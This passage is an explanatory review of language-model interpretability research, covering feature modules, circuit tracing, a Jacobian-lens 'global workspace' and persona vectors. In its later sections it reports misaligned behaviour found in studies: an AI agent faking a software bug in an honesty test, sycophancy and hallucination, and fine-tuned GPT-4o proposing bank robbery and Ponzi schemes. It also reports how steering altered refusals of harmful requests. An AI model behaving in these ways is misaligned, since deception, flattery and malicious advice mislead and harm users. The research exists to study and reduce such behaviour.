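Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, went further and tested their groups by changing them. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a ready-made SAE for each layer. For a prompt such as one asking for China's capital, they built groups in four steps:

- At each word, keep the five most active latents in every layer.
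- Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths rise and fall together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
- Discard latents that fire on more than 1% of words in a large collection of text.
- Treat each set of latents that is still connected as one module.

When the researchers switched modules off, usually only two or three had much effect on the answer. The most important modules for China were the same whether the prompt asked about its capital or its currency.

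The researchers then wrote new prompts in a different format. In each, they switched off the module for one concept in the question and strengthened the module for another. When they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module in a question about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja". When they also replaced the "capital" module with the "language" module, it answered "English", Nigeria's official language.

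| Task | Success when replacing the country or word | Success when replacing what the prompt asks about it | Success when replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five changes to 8 verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are impressive. The modules combined as a simple description predicts, and removing them did little damage to the other tasks. Changing only the most influential latent for each concept was less effective, with success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on the country questions, so one latent accounted for much of the effect but the rest of the group added to it.

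The verb modules were much less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, including questions about countries. When the researchers tried to replace "break" with "sink" in a question about the past tense, the model answered "sought". When they tried to replace "hide" with "sink", it answered "slid". The "sink" module may have been for words beginning with s in general.

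The procedure extracted the modules automatically, but the researchers chose by hand which ones represented each concept. For translation and verbs, they often combined several modules. For verbs, they used a different selection for each pair of verb and question because this steered the model best.

The correlations can also be high between latents that stand for unrelated things. If two latents are active in a prompt only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1. On short prompts, the method may therefore collect little more than latents that are active on the same words. This might explain why some modules for "beautiful" included latents about Scotland. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin instead measure which features are active together over a million words and word pieces, and look for communities like those that neuroscientists study in the brain.

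### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

An ordinary SAE produces a flat list of features, with nothing to link "dog" to "spaniel". Some newer designs are meant to learn general and specific features together. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small set of latents, then with a larger set that includes the small one, and so on. This encourages the small set to learn general concepts. It also discourages absorption, because the smallest set may have no latent for "short" that could fire in place of the one for "begins with S".

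To find parents and children in such a dictionary, researchers usually check how often the parent is active when the child is:

coverage = (times both fire) / (times the child fires).

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that high coverage is not enough to identify one latent as the parent of another. One latent with no discernible meaning fired on about 20% of words, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child.

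They added a condition about direction. A linear probe finds the direction that best identifies when the child is active, and both the child's direction and the parent's must be close to it. The pair's score is the lower of the two similarities. If the child's similarity is 0.7 and the parent's is 0.1, the pair scores 0.1 and fails.

In a Tree SAE, a latent with a parent can fire only when its parent does. Each level, together with the levels above it, has to reconstruct the activation. Training also moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with too few children. The researchers report that Tree SAEs produced many more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier designs and performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on other tests.

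The design imposes a tree, so finding one in the finished dictionary is no evidence that the language model has one. The coherent pairs are better evidence, since they suggest that activations for a specific concept often include the direction for a broader one. But both conditions concern only when latents fire and where they point. Showing that the model uses "time" as a common part of "morning" and "weekdays" would require changing the parent and checking that the effects of all its children change accordingly.

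### Circuit tracing

Two features can fire together without affecting each other. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, estimates how much each feature contributes to later features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model that keeps the original's attention heads but replaces its neurons with a much larger set of features. They train the features to reproduce what the neurons add to the residual stream while keeping few active at once, which makes the features easier to label. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

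In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original predicted the right word with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers add error terms for what the features don't reproduce, and they fix which words each attention head draws information from. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. For example, an earlier feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible answers.

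The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers keep only the features that most influence the answer, which reduces the number of features about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group the features by hand into "supernodes".

Which features belong together depends on the prompt. When the test model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features for the word "digital" were active, each responding to different contexts or capitalisation. The researchers combined them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three fed the same later features. On another prompt, the differences might matter. The researchers tried to form groups automatically, for example by clustering features with similar connections,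 but no method produced all the groups they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. After grouping the features, the researchers found two main paths:

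Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say "Austin"

They then tested the groups by changing them in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something that is not a capital |
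| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last test, which swapped in these features, is the most convincing, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin to answer "Sacramento". But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two steps. The two-step description alone would therefore lead someone to underestimate how likely the model is to say "Austin" when its Texas features are off.

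The researchers settled the groups before testing them, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. However, the tests are too coarse to show that each group contains the right features. The researchers changed a whole supernode at a time and checked mainly whether the effects went in the predicted direction. They also tried different layers and used the one with the greatest effect. A group that included one irrelevant feature would probably have passed too.

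The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming couplets Claude wrote. For the rest, they could not tell whether Claude didn't plan the rhyme or the replacement model lacked the right features.

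Some failures come from holding the attention heads fixed. In one multiple-choice question, Claude correctly answers that the Second World War ended in 1945, which is option B. The graph shows that the model picked up "B" from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

The groups also don't carry over well from one prompt to another. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example is active on text about Texas law and government, which was irrelevant in that example but could be important in others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a supernode for saying "during" would need different members on different prompts. Larger dictionaries made the features even more specific.

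### Groups in the connections

The case for treating a group of features as part of the network is stronger if a later feature responds to all its members in the same way. InceptionV1, for example, combines features for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector for both. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "harmful requests" receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, so nobody had to decide by hand that the specific features belong together. Because the specific features are active mainly in ordinary text and the general ones mainly in conversations with the assistant, the researchers think the model formed the general concept during the later training that made it an assistant.

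Ideally, researchers could find all such groups from the connections alone, without choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that has no effect. Giving more weight to connections between features that are active together removes many of these meaningless connections, but it also hides those through which one feature keeps another inactive.

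The researchers had more success with addition. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, one group of features computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while another estimates the answer at around 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the last-digit group stopped working properly but the estimate was mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98. The connections between these types of feature followed the same pattern across the whole range of sums.

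These are the best-supported groups in the study, but that support depends on researchers being able to test every input to the task. When the team first labelled the addition features from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request.

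## Do language models have a central workspace?

The groups of features that researchers trace on one prompt seldom carry over to another. A more useful high-level description would have variables that many tasks share. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that Anthropic's Claude models have such variables. On their account, a model keeps a small number of concepts at a time in a form that many computations can use, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They looked for these concepts along linear directions, one for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary.

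### A theory from neuroscience

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. People become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processors can read. The workspace holds very little at a time, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed a version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* describes entry to the workspace as all or nothing. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself, which they call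 ignition.

The theory concerns access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The Anthropic researchers take no position on the separate question of whether having this access also feels like anything. They used the theory to guide their search. People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers looked for information that a model could talk about, then tested whether the model also reasons with it.

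### The Jacobian lens

A transformer scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the final layer's activation by that token's vector. Activations in the middle layers are not yet in a form suited to this scoring. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce a given token, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose we change the activation at one layer and one position by a tiny amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at every later one. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it:

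change in final activation ≈ Jacobian × δ.

The Jacobian is a matrix, or table of numbers, that gives the effect of each entry of the earlier activation on each entry of the final one. It varies with the prompt because a model uses the same concept in different ways. The researchers therefore average it over positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix J for each layer, which reflects what an activation tends to make the model output across prompts.

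The last step turns the matrix into directions. If u is the vector that scores the token "spider" after the last layer, a small change δ in the earlier layer changes that score on average by

u · (Jδ) = (uJ) · δ,

so uJ is the J-lens direction for "spider" in that layer. Take activations of only two numbers. Suppose that raising the first number by 1 always raises the score for "spider" by 1, while raising the second by 1 does so in half the passages and has no effect in the others. The direction is then (1, 0.5), and an activation of (2, 4) has a reading of 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. Ranking the readings for all tokens gives a list of words for each activation.

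The older logit lens skips the averaging and applies the final scoring vectors directly to the middle layers, but it works well only towards the end of the network. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to produce the final answer too early. The J-lens is worse than both at predicting the next token through most of the network, but better at finding the intermediate steps, even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages.

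### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few J-lens directions, each with a positive strength. A model has more tokens, and so more J-lens directions, than its activations have dimensions. Combining any number of these directions, with positive or negative strengths, could therefore produce every possible activation, so the researchers set a limit, usually of 25 directions or fewer.

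This limit makes the J-space different from a line or plane through the origin, which contains the sum of any two of its members. Suppose the J-lens directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one is allowed at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their sum, (1, 1), or the negative (−1, 0). With a limit of 25, the sum of two activations that each use 25 directions, with none in common, would generally need 50 directions and so fall outside the J-space.

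Any activation can be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The split depends on the maximum number of directions allowed. The researchers used 16 in one experiment and 25 in another, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The J-space's size depends partly on how it is defined, because the network itself has no boundary showing where it ends.

### From soccer to rugby

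In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. The researchers measured the activation's strength along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude then answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item from outside the top ten into the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

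In a related test, the researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while Claude read the question. Claude reported lightning when it had to name the thought, and did not say the word earlier in its answer.

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so these experiments were expected to succeed. Comparing the J-space part of a concept's representation with the rest is more informative. The researchers measured the whole representation separately, by averaging activations on requests to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6–7% of its variance lay in the J-space. They then swapped either this part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. They did the same for questions that take two steps to answer, where the J-space part accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

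| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder's small effect came mostly through the J-space, because later layers recomputed the concept from the remainder. A probe trained on the whole activation could detect the concept well from the other 90% or so, even though steering along that part would have very little effect.

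### From spider to ant

The two-step questions provide better evidence of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the answer that fit the new word the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

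The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. Nanda raises a subtler version of this worry in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. A model might represent a general "Frenchness", which gives "Paris" when combined with "capital city" and "France" when combined with "country", without ever working out the country first. If either explanation were right, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this convincing, but on some of the prompts he examined in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective, so models may skip the intermediate step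 in some cases.

Arithmetic gives a sharper test, because we can work out what each swap should do. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the most likely answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swaps had only pushed 63 towards the output, both answers would have been the same. The researchers also found a concept for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 21 × 3 + 7 = 70.

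However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result in it. The researchers drew an attribution graph for this sum, using J-lens directions in place of learned features. Most of the influence on the answer passed through the parts that the directions did not capture.

The model can also bring a concept into the J-space while writing about something else. Researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, and the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven". For simple concepts and sums, however, mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added little, so the result may not show that the model controls what it thinks about. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant did reduce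 its presence there.

### One edit, several questions

If the J-space is a workspace, a single concept in it should serve many computations. The researchers made the same edit, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space, for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the same edit changed the currency to the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have changed all the answers.

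The full experiment had four categories, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. Swaps worked best for countries, where the intended answer came first in 42 of 48 swaps. Months worked less well, animals rarely worked, and none of the 48 swaps for number words succeeded. Over all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 40%, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

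Swaps worked best when the original concept was already strong along its J-lens direction, as countries usually were. Measuring this strength beforehand therefore gives some idea of whether an edit will work. But the researchers cannot tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or stores them in it along directions that the lens misses.

### What the model does without it

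The clearest example of a computation that bypasses the J-space comes from a Spanish passage. The researchers gave Claude eight passages in various languages and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another, for example "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

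"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the model can have a concept in the J-space without using it for the task at hand. An observer who read only the lens could not have told whether the model was using the concept.

The character count that Claude models use to break lines, described earlier, does not always appear in the J-lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text of fixed width, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had the count in every case, but moved it into the J-space only when it had to report the count or do something new with it.

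To see what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They spared the tokens that the intact model considered likeliest to come next, so as not to damage its speech directly. In ordinary text, the model's predictions mostly stayed the same. The effects on 14 tasks were very uneven:

| Little or no loss, even with the heaviest ablation | Large loss |
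|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions (accuracy near zero) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translation |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

On most of the tasks in the right-hand column, the damaged Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. In a separate experiment, a milder ablation made Claude's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical, whether the experience was its own or an imagined person's.

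The researchers interpret the table as separating automatic processing from flexible reasoning. The columns also differ in what the model has to produce. The tasks on the left let it choose from options or copy from a passage, while those on the right mostly require it to produce the content itself. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both test stored facts, but only trivia suffered. Sparing the most likely next tokens would not protect words the model planned to use later, so some of the damage may be to planned wording rather than to reasoning. The two-step questions are harder to explain this way, because swapping their intermediate step changes the answer to the one that fits the new step.

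### How much it holds and what it connects to

At any one position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active above chance, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activation. The summary for general readers therefore describes a space that holds a few dozen concepts, but several directions often stand for one idea. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list, "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" also appeared in the J-lens.

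The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were in the J-lens at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was in the J-lens after the first few words, including animals that had not yet appeared. The model was evidently representing the category rather than storing the individual words. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-lens within a few words.

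Two simple concepts could share the space without interfering with each other, but a concept and a calculation shared it much less easily. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out a sum while copying a sentence, the two were rarely present at the same word. The answer to the sum reached the top of the J-lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the sum to work out.

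The J-space also has unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplify a J-lens direction up to about ten times as much as a random direction, and they hardly amplify an ordinary neuron's output. A few attention heads specialise in copying J-lens directions from one word to another. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported planted thoughts in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled other heads at random.

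Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible AI consciousness at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, point out a weakness in this argument. The J-lens picks out directions that strongly affect the model's output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside it too, even if each acts in its own way. The difference is also smaller by a simpler measure. The researchers compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens directions and directions from neighbouring neurons. In the middle layers, the closest match was a J-lens direction for 60–65% of neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experiment on attention heads is better evidence, because disabling the heads had a specific effect on behaviour.

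### How close is the comparison with the brain?

The clearest difference is that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of connections, while a transformer processes each word in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache think a transformer can partly make up for the lack of loops by carrying out successive steps in successive layers, as in the sum above, and by reading back the words it has written. They also expect the human workspace to rely on cells with special shapes and long connections, whereas J-lens directions use the same numbers as everything else in the activation.

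They were not convinced that the first draft showed ignition, and suggested varying the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, to see whether it enters the J-space suddenly. The researchers later added an experiment that replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, in sentences such as one about where the speaker's sister wants to travel. As the blend changed, the activation in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. At the most ambiguous blend, it settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

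This resembles ignition, and it happens at about the depth where the J-lens begins to give sensible readings. However, the part of the activation outside the J-space also began to switch sharply, only slightly later. Many networks with several layers of thresholds might sharpen an ambiguous input like this without concepts competing for limited space. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but they still think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They hold that being conscious of something is just having it available in a central workspace, so for them the finding bears directly on machine consciousness.

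Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are more cautious on this point. They think the results should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that language models have experiences, but remain highly uncertain. For the question of abstraction, the more useful part of their commentary separates three claims:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
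- The stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, and connects specialised modules by sending all of them the same information.

The researchers find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. They say they have not shown separate modules, which the third claim needs. If only the first is true, "the workspace" is a name for many concepts that happen to have similar uses, and we can't predict much about one concept from experiments on another. The contrast between countries and number words fits this weaker reading, although an imperfect lens could also explain it.

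Nanda is less concerned with whether the comparison with the brain holds. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. His team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are not unique to Claude. He suspects that some of the more detailed claims about the structure of the J-space will not hold for other models.

He also proposes a reason why such a memory should exist. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before later text determines which of them are relevant. Later computations can find these facts most easily if "basketball" always has the same direction, whichever player it came from. Because one of those computations outputs the word "basketball", the direction tends to line up with that word's token. On this account, a fact passed only from one circuit to one other doesn't need a shared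 direction, and the J-lens would probably miss it.

### What the lens misses

The lens's most obvious limitation is that it only covers concepts with single-token names. For a question that depends on photosynthesis, it shows at best "phot". To get round this, the researchers built a second lens for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the activations just before each word would naturally appear. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven while the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The second lens works about equally well for long and short words, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

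In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens gives mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could express in words, or the average Jacobian may be too crude to read them so far from the output. The ambiguity experiment suggests that the network does change at that depth, but it does not rule out earlier concepts that the lens cannot detect. Even in the middle layers, the researchers cannot make sense of some lists of tokens, and they have not measured how often this happens.

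Because the lists are unordered, they also leave out how the concepts are related. The researchers think the model may well impose further structure on the concepts.

### Is the J-space a clean abstraction?

Researchers can certainly find its variables in the network, and their method is a particular strength. Researchers who train an alignment map to make swaps succeed can find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. The J-lens avoids most of this danger because the researchers compute it once, from ordinary text, and then use the same directions for tasks involving spiders, sports and arithmetic. They chose the range of layers for their swaps, and sometimes the strength, but these choices give them far less freedom than training a map would.

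Changing the variables has the predicted effect in many cases, but a user would have to know which ones. A success rate of 70% on two-step questions is high for an edit to two directions in a large model, but the edit still fails often. The J-space is close to what a clean abstraction requires for facts about countries, but it fails completely for number words in the same experiment.

The account has also led to a successful new prediction. If a model reasons with the concepts it is ready to talk about, training it to talk about something in a given situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to talk. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. They then tested it without interruptions by asking for progress reports on work in which an AI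 agent had faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the model without the training. On a second test of honesty, a similar removal undid only about half the improvement.

The remaining condition is that the details beneath the variables make no difference. This is false for the model as a whole, since it can write Spanish, break lines and add 4 to 17 without using the J-space. The condition nearly holds for two-step questions. When the researchers held the intermediate concept's strengths in the J-space fixed, swapping the rest of the representation changed only 6% of the answers. A description that applies to some tasks can still be useful if people know which tasks those are. The researchers suggest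 that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it when the processing is routine. But they say they cannot predict which kind a new task will be. They also suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but this would make the rule true by definition and useless for prediction.

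A high-level model in the sense of causal abstraction also needs rules for getting from one variable to the next, and the J-lens supplies only the variables. The same concept can play different roles at different depths, so seeing that it is active is not enough to identify its role. In one experiment, the researchers described a trip with croissants and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude to name a country that the sentence was not about. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space made Claude about five times as likely to say France by mistake, while removing it from the late part made Claude less likely to say France.

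If the J-lens shows "spider" and "legs", a reader can supply the missing fact from their own knowledge and predict that the model will answer 8. The prediction is correct because the model has learned the same fact. If the model had learned that spiders have six legs, the J-lens could show the same two words, and the reader would predict the model's answer incorrectly.

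## Can character and mood be captured by a few directions?

Concepts such as "spider" and "France" enter and leave a model's workspace within a few words. People also describe models by broader dispositions, such as flattering users or making things up. If one direction set such a disposition, a single number could summarise the model's behaviour across thousands of conversations.

### Computing a persona vector

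In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait, instruct it again to avoid the trait, and ask it questions under both instructions. They average the activations over the words of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtract:

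persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and its average is (6, 5) over flattering answers and (3, 1) over plain ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. To measure flattery in a new answer with average activation (5, 5), we multiply that activation by the persona vector entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the vector's length: (5 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 7. The same calculation gives 7.6 for the flattering average and 2.6 for the plain one, so the new answer looks flattering. Subtracting half the persona vector from the new answer's activation gives (3.5, 3), which lowers the result to 4.5.

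Chen and colleagues studied vectors for "evil", sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recount in *The Persona Selection Model* that adding one of these vectors produced the matching behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training all moved the model's activations along the same vectors. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into finer features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so this single vector summarises several features.

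### Which traits respond

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b scored each trait from 0 to 100 in its own answers and Qwen3-8B's, with and without steering. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak at first and grew stronger when they added the vector, 24 were already strong and hardly changed, and one was weak and stayed weak. Steering had the largest effects on traits that the models' training discourages, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

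The traits that hardly changed include all nine that concern carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful. Zeng and colleagues regard these as part of the models' default way of working. But a trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points, so adding the vector can't show whether the direction controls the trait. Testing that would require subtracting the vector and checking whether the trait weakens.

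The vectors also don't always combine independently. The researchers tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, and with some pairs both traits came out much weaker than when each was steered alone. In gpt-oss-20b, they could not compute an "evil" vector because the model refused to write the examples. But a vector from a version fine-tuned (trained further) on a small set of examples worked in the original model. The original model therefore did have such a direction, but the method had failed to find it.

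### A hallucination vector that changes refusals

Steering can have its intended effect and leave general ability intact but still change something else. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested a technique that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait so that training doesn't build it into the weights.

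They fine-tuned three models on answers full of hallucinations, with and without this protection. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the strength of the vector. The share of harmful requests that the models carried out changed far more:

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no vector | Harmful requests carried out, strongest vector | Hallucination score, strongest vector |
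|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

All three hallucination scores began above 96%, so the "hallucination" vector did much more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had weakened refusals and that the vector counteracted this. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller, and safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the model had become safer. Each result comes from a single training run, but the shifts in the table are too large for that to matter much. Testing only the target trait and general ability would not have revealed these shifts.

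### Bad code, bad character

The best evidence that models have broad dispositions comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

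Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, they asked it for ways to make money quickly, and it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

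To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They compared each latent's average activity before and after the fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the original model with each. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others relate to sarcasm.

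The researchers selected these latents because they caused misalignment, so that effect is expected. But subtracting them also made misaligned models behave better, and the change in the toxic persona latent's activation was enough to separate all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this activation had already risen, but the usual test still found no misaligned answers.

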